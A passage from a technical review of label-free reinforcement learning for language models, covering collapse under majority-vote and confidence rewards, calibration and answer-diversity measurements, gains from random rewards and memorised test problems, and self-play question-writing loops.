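Most of the errors were underestimates. The average forecast was a 46% chance of collapse, but 71% of the runs collapsed. In one ordinary network, the initial answers were so confident that the theory predicted almost no amplification, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. These collapses are a serious problem for the claim that a confident model is safe at any size. The forecasts were too low partly because the kernel changes during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through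 the data. But the kernels of the ordinary networks changed much less, so their unexpected collapses have some other cause.

One possible explanation is that a network has several shared directions. Ding tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for giving both answers equally often across the batch. With a large enough bonus, the network stopped giving the same answer to every input, but its accuracy still fell to about 50%. It had become confident in an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs evenly and had little to do with the sums. Counting the distinct answers in a batch would not detect this failure.

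### What a test on a language model would have to show

Ding did not test a pretrained language model and calls doing so the most important next step. The theory leaves out written reasoning and uses only two answers per question, although Ding's simulations with three to six answers gave similar results. The critical number also depends on the optimiser. At the same coupling, it was about nine times as large with Adam, which researchers commonly use for language models, as with plain gradient steps.

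A convincing test would measure a language model's coupling and initial answer shares, forecast the critical number of questions, and only then train on sets above and below it. The forecast would have to be correct for both DAPO and an easier set such as MATH, with no constant adjusted afterwards. It would also have to be more accurate than simple rules, such as predicting collapse for every set of more than 500 questions.

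The researchers would then need to vary only the shared direction, by removing from each update the part that shifts the answers to all questions alike and later restoring it. Ye and colleagues did something similar when they excluded the answer tokens from the update, and their models stayed stable. But this also stops the votes from directly affecting each question's own answer, so it does not isolate the shared part.

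The timing of collapse offers another check. Once the number of questions is well above the critical number, adding more does not change how fast the shared shift grows. Training on 2,048 or 16,384 similar questions should therefore collapse after roughly the same number of steps, even though the model will have seen each question in the smaller set eight times as often.

The most informative experiment may be a larger version of the run with wrong majorities, using several thousand questions that the model answers consistently but wrongly. He and colleagues attribute collapse to a mismatch between confidence and correctness, whereas in Ding's theory it makes no difference whether the leading answers are right. Under Ding's theory, the model would settle on a different wrong answer to each question and keep its other abilities, while under He and colleagues' explanation it should collapse.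 Shafayat and colleagues' stable runs on the easiest DAPO problems cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the model's answers to those problems were both more consistent and more often correct.

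## Measurements of calibration and answer diversity

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident in each of 50 answers and 40 of them are right, its confidence is well calibrated. Self-rewarded training reinforces agreement or certainty without checking either against correct answers, so it could easily make a model overconfident. The measurements mostly support this, but the results vary a lot with the kind of confidence measured.

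### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence rewards are computed from token probability, and a majority vote estimates answer share. Stated confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer when the prompt asks for one. The three can disagree; for example, a model may write "0.95" after an answer that appears in only a tenth of its responses.

Researchers usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin *B<sub>m</sub>* by its size:

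$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

A low ECE alone does not make confidence useful. A model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

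### The same change raises accuracy and calibration error

Suppose we sample a model many times on each of 100 questions, and its most common answer is right on 60 of them. On 50 of the questions, the most common answer makes up 82% of the samples and is right on 40. On the other 50, it makes up 42% of the samples and is right on 20. Where the most common answer is wrong, the right answer makes up 15% of the samples on average. Majority-vote training then makes the model give its original most common answer to each question every time.

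| | Before training | After lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the leading answer | 62% | 100% |
| Leading answers that are right | 60% | 60% |
| ECE of the leading answer's share | 2 points | 40 points |
| Pass@1 | 47% | 60% |
| AUROC of the leading answer's share | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Training adds 38 points to the average leading share, about 19 for right answers and 19 for wrong ones. Right answers lose 6 points on questions where a wrong answer leads, so pass@1 rises by 13 points. Because no leading answer changes, all 38 points also add to the calibration error. If lock-in is the only effect of training, the gain in pass@1 can't be separated from the miscalibration.

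The final error is 100% minus the majority accuracy. It would be only 5 points on an easy set where the majority is right 95% of the time, so a test on easy questions can make the damage look small. Researchers can track the leading share, which Lin and colleagues record as the "match rate", without an answer key, but they need one to calculate the error.

### Stated confidence under majority-vote training

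The most direct before-and-after figures come from *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on test questions without the answers, with 32 responses per question. In one variant, the reward was the majority-vote reward (1 or 0) minus the squared difference between that reward and the model's stated confidence. The table compares this variant with the untrained models. NQ and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions.

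| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 59.4 → 74.4 | 38.3 → 15.8 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 20.4 → 26.7 | 73.9 → 59.5 | 0.65 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | NQ | 8.6 → 10.9 | 85.9 → 83.6 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 9.6 → 11.0 | 83.1 → 85.3 | 0.70 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | AMC | 62.8 → 72.5 | 33.8 → 24.9 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 21.7 → 31.3 | 75.3 → 45.0 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
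| Qwen3-8B | NQ | 9.6 → 15.5 | 87.3 → 75.1 | 0.62 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 12.8 → 14.0 | 82.2 → 84.7 | 0.60 → 0.55 |

The error fell in six of the eight cases, whereas the lock-in example would lead us to expect a rise. The main reason is that stated confidence could barely increase. It already averaged between 93% and 98% on all of these tests before training, so any gain in accuracy reduced the error. The variant also penalised high confidence in minority answers, unlike plain majority-vote training. These results therefore don't show that voting improves calibration. After training, the models were still very overconfident on every test except AMC.

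Zhang and colleagues' own method does much better, cutting Qwen3-4B's error on AIME 2024 from 73.9 points to 6.5. It asks the model to state a confidence equal to its answer's share in a stored record of responses. The record starts with the untrained model's responses and moves only 1% of the way towards the latest ones after each pass, so the untrained model's responses still make up about two thirds of it after the 40 passes of the AIME runs.

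Disagreement among the untrained model's answers was thus a usable measure of uncertainty, and the method works by recording it before lock-in erases it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the shares came from the current model instead, agreement and stated confidence could raise each other until every response gave the same wrong answer with near-100% confidence. When they trained with the vote reward alone, without a confidence reward, the model kept the accuracy gain but was substantially worse calibrated than under the full method.

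### How much of the overconfidence comes from self-reward

Rewarding correct answers can also make a model overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with ground-truth rewards, and its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 88% to above 98%. Expected calibration error can fall just because accuracy improves, so they also report a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. The 88% is presumably the confidence the model stated, because the paper's token-based measure multiplies all the token probabilities in a response, which would give a value close to zero for a long solution.

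One reason is that an ordinary reward for correctness gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They place this reward at the overconfident end of the schemes they compare. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that such a reward does not penalise guessing, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports overconfidence in Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning.

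However, the effect on ECE is often small. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with correct answers, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 34.4 to 31.5 points on eight mathematics tests, where accuracy improved. On eight tests of other subjects, ECE rose from 46.9 to 51.5 points.

For questions the model trains on, the source of the labels matters far more. Zhang and colleagues trained the same two models with a reward for accuracy and stated confidence based on the correct answers to the test questions:

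| Model | Test | ECE with majority votes | ECE with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 15.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 59.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | AMC | 24.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

Replacing the correct answers with majority votes therefore added between 10 and 59 points of error, as the lock-in example would suggest. The model locks in on the right answer when trained with correct answers, so share and accuracy approach 100% together, but training with votes also makes it certain of its wrong majorities. The comparison doesn't extend to new questions, on which models trained with correct answers are overconfident too.

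The programming experiments of Jin and colleagues allow a similar comparison for token probabilities. By step 100, self-certainty had risen from 23.8 to 24.5 in the run rewarded for passing test cases, and to between 30.6 and 36.2 in the four runs with confidence rewards. Entropy, which they estimated from the probabilities of the sampled tokens, fell from 1.05 to 0.92 with test cases and to between 0.10 and 0.21 with confidence rewards. Nearly all of the increase in certainty therefore came from the self-assigned reward. The models did not become correspondingly more accurate, although these figures can't be converted to an ECE because self-certainty is not a probability.

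### Fewer different answers

Answer entropy measures how widely a model's responses spread over different final answers. If *q*(*a*) is the share of answer *a*, then

$$H_{\mathrm{ans}}=-\sum_a q(a)\log q(a).$$

In the earlier counting question, where the eight responses split five, two and one, it is 0.90. After lock-in it is zero.

Most of the answers a model drops are wrong, so losing answers is not bad in itself. Ground-truth training also reduces variety, because its reward does not favour giving several answers or solutions. Any mixture of correct responses is as accurate as a single one, so *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* overstates the effect when it argues that a model with maximal accuracy must put all its probability on one correct response. But Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on correct answers kept a much larger and more stable number of distinct answers than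 one trained on majority votes.

Pass@k is a better test of harm because it falls only when right answers disappear from the model's samples. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that majority-vote training cut the pass@k of Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024 from 35.5% to 14.9%. Pass@1 after training was 10.8%, so extra attempts added only about four points. Extra attempts helped more on the other benchmarks. The trained model had a pass@1 of 3.3% and a pass@k of 17.6% on AIME 2025, and 42.2% and 60.0% on AMC. Training directly for pass@k with the same pseudo-labels gave a higher pass@k on AIME 2024, 27.0%, but this was still well below the untrained model's 35.5%.

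The results for programming are milder. At step 80, the model that Jin and colleagues trained on test cases solved 17.9% of problems in one attempt and 30.8% in eight, compared with 14.0% and 26.5% for the model trained with the token-level entropy reward. Extra attempts helped both models by almost the same amount, so the confidence reward had lowered accuracy without further reducing variety. Variety did fall later in training in at least one case. With probability disparity as the reward, pass@32 on AIME 2024 dropped from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105, a loss of five of the 30 problems.

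Whether minority answers survive can depend on when a bonus for rare answers is added. Hwang and Hwang tested such a bonus with a weight of 0.6. Training did not collapse when they added it before dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, but every run collapsed when they added it afterwards at the same weight. The order matters because the division widens the gap between majority and minority rewards. In a group of eight with seven matching responses and one different one, the standard deviation of the vote rewards is 0.33, so the gap grows from 1 to about 3. A bonus added after the division has to overcome this larger gap, which takes a weight of about 1.55 instead of 0.51.

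### The closing gap between single responses and the vote

Majority-vote training teaches single responses to match the vote, so it can help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single response. *CoRE* reports an average gain of 20.4 points across 42 model-test combinations. But unless some majority answers change, training can raise pass@1 by no more than the initial gap between pass@1 and majority accuracy. In the 100-question example, that gap is 13 points before training and zero afterwards.

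In the 20-step runs of Wilson and colleagues on MATH-500, the gap shrank by 21 points when training used majority votes and by 16 when it used correct answers. Training with correct answers improved the majority vote itself more.

Closing the gap also removes the training signal. If the leading answer has share *p*, the average squared advantage under a majority-vote reward is

$$p\,(1-p)^2+(1-p)\,p^2=p(1-p).$$

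The reward variance is 0.24 when 62% of responses give the majority answer and 0.01 when 99% do. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation keeps the remaining updates large, but they become rare. At 99%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain any disagreement, and in most of those the update makes a single dissenting response less likely. The vote then provides almost no training signal, even on questions where the majority answer is wrong.

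Switching the reward to correct answers at that point may not help. If 15% of the model's responses to a question are correct, a group of eight includes a correct one 73% of the time. If training has reduced that share to 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred does. In the rest, every response earns zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update. Jin and colleagues give a similar explanation for the poor results of switching late from self-certainty to test cases.

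### Does confidence still rank right answers above wrong ones?

In principle, a model can lose its calibration but keep its ranking. Suppose training raises the two groups of leading shares in the 100-question example from 82% and 42% to 99.9% and 99%. The ECE rises from 2 points to 39, but the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order is the same. With a few labelled questions, one could convert the inflated shares back into sensible probabilities. However, the two groups are hard to tell apart by sampling. If 32 responses are sampled per question, all 32 agree 97% of the time when the share is 99.9% and 72% of the time when it is 99%, so most questions look identical, and at full lock-in the ranking is lost.

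Answer share can remain informative if training stops before that point. *RESTRAIN* (2025) examined Qwen3-4B-Base after 510 steps of label-free training on DAPO and found that the majority answer's likelihood of being right fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell. But the training method is designed to avoid lock-in by giving less weight to questions with little agreement and spreading credit over several answers, so the result may not hold for the ordinary majority-vote reward.

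The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. AUROC fell in six of eight cases in Zhang and colleagues' majority-vote runs. The largest drop was from 0.70 to a near-random 0.55, for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA. AUROC rose by about 0.1 for Qwen3-8B on both mathematics tests. Each test has between 30 and 200 questions, so the smaller changes could be noise. By comparison, ground-truth training barely changed AUROC in Wang and colleagues' experiments, from 0.72 to 0.73 in mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.64 elsewhere.

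Jin and colleagues tested token probabilities in the programming runs. They sampled eight responses to each of 279 problems at step 105 and compared the model's certainty in right and wrong programs using the rank-biserial correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. The correlation was weaker after training with any of the four confidence rewards than after training on test cases. Certainty had risen for both right and wrong programs, so the two distributions overlapped more. This supports the view that confidence training damages the ranking, although training on test cases may explain part of the difference by improving it.

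The analysis also pools responses to different problems. A model may be more certain on easy problems, where it is usually right, and this alone would produce a positive correlation. A confidence reward depends on the correlation within each problem, because each update compares responses to the same problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) names a correlation between confidence and correctness on the target questions as a condition for entropy rewards to be informative. A pooled correlation can be positive even if that condition fails within every problem.

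Self-certainty did better in an experiment outside mathematics and programming. In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on cybersecurity questions and measured the error rate among its most confident answers to a 500-question test. They ranked the answers by how closely several responses agreed in meaning, a confidence measure that training had not optimised. Among the top 5%, the average error rate was 65.0% for the untrained model, 28.3% after training with self-certainty and 36.7% after training with correct answers.

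So this training did not make confident errors more common. But the paper's two models trained with self-certainty had overall error rates of 30% and 25%, so their most confident answers were hardly more reliable than the rest. When Ma and colleagues ranked answers by self-certainty, the error rate was 18.2% in the top 20% and 24.9% in the top 5%. The top 5% is only 25 questions, so the difference may be chance, but extremely certain answers were at least no more reliable than those with moderately high certainty.

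## Comparisons across models: which gain and which collapse

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang et al. conclude that confidence rewards help base models but do little for instruction-tuned ones. He et al. found that further-trained models often last longer before they collapse. The two findings are compatible because a model can have little room to improve its accuracy and still train for many steps before it collapses.

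### Base and instruction-tuned versions of one model

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the same MATH problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved when self-certainty was the reward.

| Step | Base, MATH500 | Tuned, MATH500 | Base, GSM8K | Tuned, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 86.0 |
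| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 77.8 | 82.1 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 75.6 | 80.2 |
| 60 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 | 74.5 |

The tuned version got worse from the start, but after step 20 the two versions declined at almost the same rate on MATH500, losing 12.9 and 12.5 points. The main difference is the base model's early gain, and even at its peak the base model scored below the tuned version's starting point. That gain on MATH500 came from better formatting, so the base model was probably learning something that instruction tuning had already taught the tuned version.

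With the other two rewards, the tuned version, which had less room to improve, took longer to collapse. Under the log-probability reward, the base model collapsed within 20 steps and the tuned one between steps 60 and 80. Under token-level entropy, the base model collapsed between steps 20 and 40 and the tuned one between steps 40 and 60.

The paper's other "base" models complicate its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but He and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B as the instruction-aligned version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The models' starting scores on AIME 2025, 26.9% and 50.0%, also look too high for small models that have only been pretrained. If both were already tuned, then two tuned models made some of the paper's largest gains, 16 and 21 points on MATH500 under token-level entropy. Much of their room for improvement probably came from responses that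 the token limit had cut off.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare more directly how much room three models had to improve. They trained each model on MATH with different rewards, selected the checkpoint with the best validation score, and averaged its accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Correct answers |
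|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 27.07 | 24.91 | 27.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 35.56 | 34.48 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.72 | 43.46 | 43.81 |

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote gave 83% to 98% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. It improved the Llama model only a little, mostly because rewarding correct answers didn't improve it much either. Rewarding self-certainty gave about 90% of the available gain on the two Qwen models but only 8% on Llama, so room to improve doesn't fully explain the difference between models.

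These scores come from the best checkpoints, so they don't measure stability. In the runs that Lu and colleagues report for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on the MATH validation problems fell to zero. Qwen3-1.7B had gained four points on average at its best checkpoint before this collapse.

Some tuned models have almost no room left to improve. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for 100 steps, and neither improved much even when rewarded for correct answers. They suggest that the models' earlier reinforcement learning had already used up the available gains. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B had also been through reinforcement learning but still made some progress on MATH, so knowing that a model is tuned isn't enough to predict whether it will improve. A short run rewarded for correct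 answers would show whether a flat result comes from the self-assigned reward or from the model.

### Blending base and tuned weights

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between base and tuned models to policy entropy at the start of training. To test this, they made intermediate models by averaging the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\mathrm{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\mathrm{base}}.$$

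They then trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward.

| Share of tuned weights, *r* | Initial entropy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

Both entropy and the share of tuned weights separate the models that gained from those that did not. Every mixture with at most 15% tuned weights gained, and neither model with 20% or more did. Mixing in tuned weights presumably also improves formatting and raises the starting score, either of which would leave less to gain. The experiment doesn't show whether entropy or one of these other effects explains the difference. The boundary lies between two mixtures whose entropies differ by only 0.053, so it would be unwise to treat a value such as 0.45 as a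 threshold for other models.

A cleaner test would change the entropy without changing the weights, for example by sampling at different temperatures. Another useful test would compare mixtures that have different entropies but the same proportion of unreadable answers.

He et al. object that entropy can't determine the outcome, because the base models in their experiments started with higher entropy and still did worse. But their evidence mainly concerns how soon reward accuracy fell. High entropy could occur with both a large early gain and an early collapse, as it did in the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B.

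### Which models last longer

He et al. trained 11 models from the Qwen and Llama families on DAPO with a majority-vote reward. Their main comparison paired a base model from each family with a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). In the Qwen pair, reward accuracy dropped to near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 0.8 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In the Llama pair, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT improved at first and collapsed later.

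All the Llama models collapsed, in an order consistent with more training delaying collapse: first the base model, then the models with extra mathematics training, then the fine-tuned model, and last the instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning did not help in the Qwen family, where the vote rewards of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the base model both reached their maximum by step 180. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extra pretraining in mathematics, kept a moderate vote reward.

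For the Qwen models, training relevant to the questions seems to have mattered, so tuning alone does not explain which models last longer. Rahman and colleagues found something similar with 16 responses per vote. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable on MATH, while every other model they tested with self-assigned rewards failed in long runs. One possible reason, based on Ding's theory, is that a model that knows the subject better should start with larger shares for its leading answers, which damps any drift towards a common answer. This is a guess, because nobody has measured those shares across these models.

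He et al. also consider Qwen models fundamentally more stable than Llama models. Their evidence supports this for DAPO, but the two families differ in pretraining data and mathematical ability, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Llama might be more stable on questions it can answer more consistently.

### The Model Collapse Step

If stronger models take longer to collapse, the time until collapse might indicate which model is worth training. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. They propose using it to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

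Reward accuracy below the 1% threshold indicates a nearly total collapse. Reward accuracy can never be lower than label accuracy, so fewer than one pseudo-label in 100 is correct at that point. A model that settled on a separate answer to each question and was right on 40% of them would never fall below the threshold. The collapsed model of Ye and colleagues wouldn't either, because it was still right on the 2.4% of problems whose answer is 1. Whether a collapsed model falls below the threshold therefore depends on the question set.

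He et al. tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They compared each model's collapse step with its gain on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with correct answers. Models that collapsed later gained more. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and the order of the models changed little when the researchers varied the training settings.

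With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. These 662 steps in total used about 1.19 billion tokens of responses, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on correct answers. The researchers say the method needs no correct answers, but computing reward accuracy requires an answer key. A count of distinct answers in each batch might replace reward accuracy, though they didn't test that.

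Seven models are very few for a claim like this. With a correlation of 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.46 to 0.99. The collapse steps also form two clusters, three at 22 or below and four at 112 or above, so much of the correlation could come from the gap between them. If the three models that collapsed early also had the three smallest gains, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 35. That figure assumes the models are independent, but models from one family share much of their training data, so the correlation might largely reflect a difference between Qwen models and the rest.

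A useful next test would be to predict the order of several new models within one family, including models like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gain little from correct answers because they have already had a lot of training. If such a model takes many steps to collapse, its late collapse step would wrongly make it look promising.

### Stable on mathematics, unstable on code

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was one of the most stable models in the experiments of He and colleagues, but it collapsed under all four confidence rewards when Jin and colleagues trained it on programming problems. Stability therefore depends on more than the model.

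The two experiments differ in both the subject and the reward, whereas Rahman and colleagues changed only the reward. On the same MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was stable with a majority-vote reward but collapsed after about 200 steps with a self-certainty reward. The type of reward alone can therefore determine whether a model collapses. It may also explain the DeepSeek model's collapse on code, although confirming this would require a run on mathematics with a confidence reward. A collapse step measured with a majority-vote reward should not be used to predict how long a model will last with a confidence reward.

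### Gains from random rewards

Many of the early successes used Qwen models. Shao and colleagues showed that some of these models improve with almost any reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority answer of the untrained model | 27.1 |
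| Majority answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of 1 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards achieved 79% of the gain from majority votes. On this model and test, a large gain is therefore weak evidence that the votes picked out good answers. The spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried Zuo and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others.

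"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" traces much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from spurious rewards to a habit from pretraining. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%. On average, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

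Random rewards favour no response on average, so it is less obvious how they could strengthen a habit. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on each update. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give a worked example with a limit of 20%. While a token's probability stays within 20% of its previous value, random rewards push it up and down equally. Outside that range, clipping removes the pushes that would move it further away and keeps those that bring it back. A token with probability 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and its probability can leave on either side. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so its probability can only leave the range at the bottom, where the remaining pushes are upward. As a result, what the model already tends to write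 becomes more likely.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced the same steady improvement, although individual runs sometimes improved or got worse by chance. This supports the explanation that clipping causes the improvement, but that explanation is still in dispute. Gupta and Joshi describe a competing account, based partly on gains in models outside the Qwen family, in which clipping is too weak to matter and random updates harm stronger models less. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy.

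### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues think the main cause is that Qwen2.5 models had seen the test problems before. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model's rate was 42.2% on AMC and 20.0% on AIME 2024, but zero on AIME 2025 and on LiveMathBench, a set from May 2025. The simplest explanation is that the older problems were in the Qwen model's training data.

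Memorization also matters for the Model Collapse Step, because He and colleagues measured gains on AIME 2024. If a Qwen2.5 model gains more on that benchmark partly because it has memorized the answers, the comparison with Llama and OLMo is unfair.

To avoid memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these when trained with correct answers. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's accuracy. They conclude that memorisation, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers.

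The audit is strong evidence of contamination, but the training experiment is weaker evidence that contamination causes the gains. Besides being new, the long arithmetic problems differ from competition mathematics in other ways. Their answers are often long decimals, so Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses. A habit of writing code might also help less when the hard part is the calculation itself. Wu and colleagues also didn't test an ordinary majority-vote reward on the new problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether that kind of training would fail.

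*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training problems don't appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This answers only part of the objection, because a large web crawl can contain copies of problems that aren't on any list, and the audit concerns the test problems, not the training problems.

The untrained models' scores may also be too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the official chat template, and that much of its apparent gain from training only raised it to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training.

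Random rewards also affect models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. One comes from the end of its main pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so the number of responses rewarded by luck can't explain why their outcomes differed. What a model learned before reinforcement learning must therefore matter, even when the checkpoints differ by a tiny fraction of their training.

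Contamination and habit probably don't account for all the gains from self-rewarded training. Lu and colleagues found that rewards based on votes also improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though only by 2.4 points. Their AIME problems, apparently from 2025 and 2026, are also too recent for the models to have memorised much. On these problems, rewards based on votes or self-certainty raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B by the equivalent of one to three problems out of 60. These gains are small, but rewarding correct answers did not raise scores much more. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found that every reward except correct answers changed the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between –0.4 and +4.5 points.

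These objections therefore lower the estimate of how much models learn early in training. But Llama models collapsed too, usually sooner, so collapse still doesn't look specific to Qwen.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model in these experiments with self-assigned rewards is Qwen3-14B-Base, which Shafayat et al. and Ye et al. both trained. The largest models outside the Qwen family have 8 billion parameters.

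Larger models were not more stable in He and colleagues' experiments. OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with extra mathematics training, collapsed about 40 steps later than the 8-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues suggest that larger models fit wrong pseudo-labels more easily, but Ye and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter run is evidence to the contrary.

Newer models may be somewhat more stable. The vote reward rose more gradually in Qwen3-1.7B-Base than in comparable Qwen2.5 models. He et al. attribute this to better-calibrated uncertainty but did not test that explanation, and the Qwen3 model still collapsed in their longest run. Stronger models also have less room to improve on old test sets such as MATH-500, so a fair comparison needs recent questions hard enough that each model gets many wrong.

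## Repeated rounds in which the model also writes questions or grades answers

In the runs described so far, people supplied the questions. Some methods have the model write them too. One copy writes questions, another answers them for a majority-vote reward, and the two take turns training. In a second kind of loop, the model grades its own open-ended responses and trains on the ones it rates higher. Both loops run in rounds, so a mistake in one round can affect the next round's questions, labels or grades. Scores that keep falling while the training data get worse are better evidence of accumulated error than scores that merely plateau.

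### Rewarding questions that split the vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start both copies from the same base model. In each round, the question writer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The writer then produces 8,000 questions, and the solver trains for 15 steps on a selection of them. The solver answers each question ten times. If *p̂* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the question writer earns

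$$r = 1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Five matching answers earn 1, seven earn 0.6, and ten earn nothing. The solver trains only on questions with three to seven matching answers, using the majority answer as the pseudo-label.

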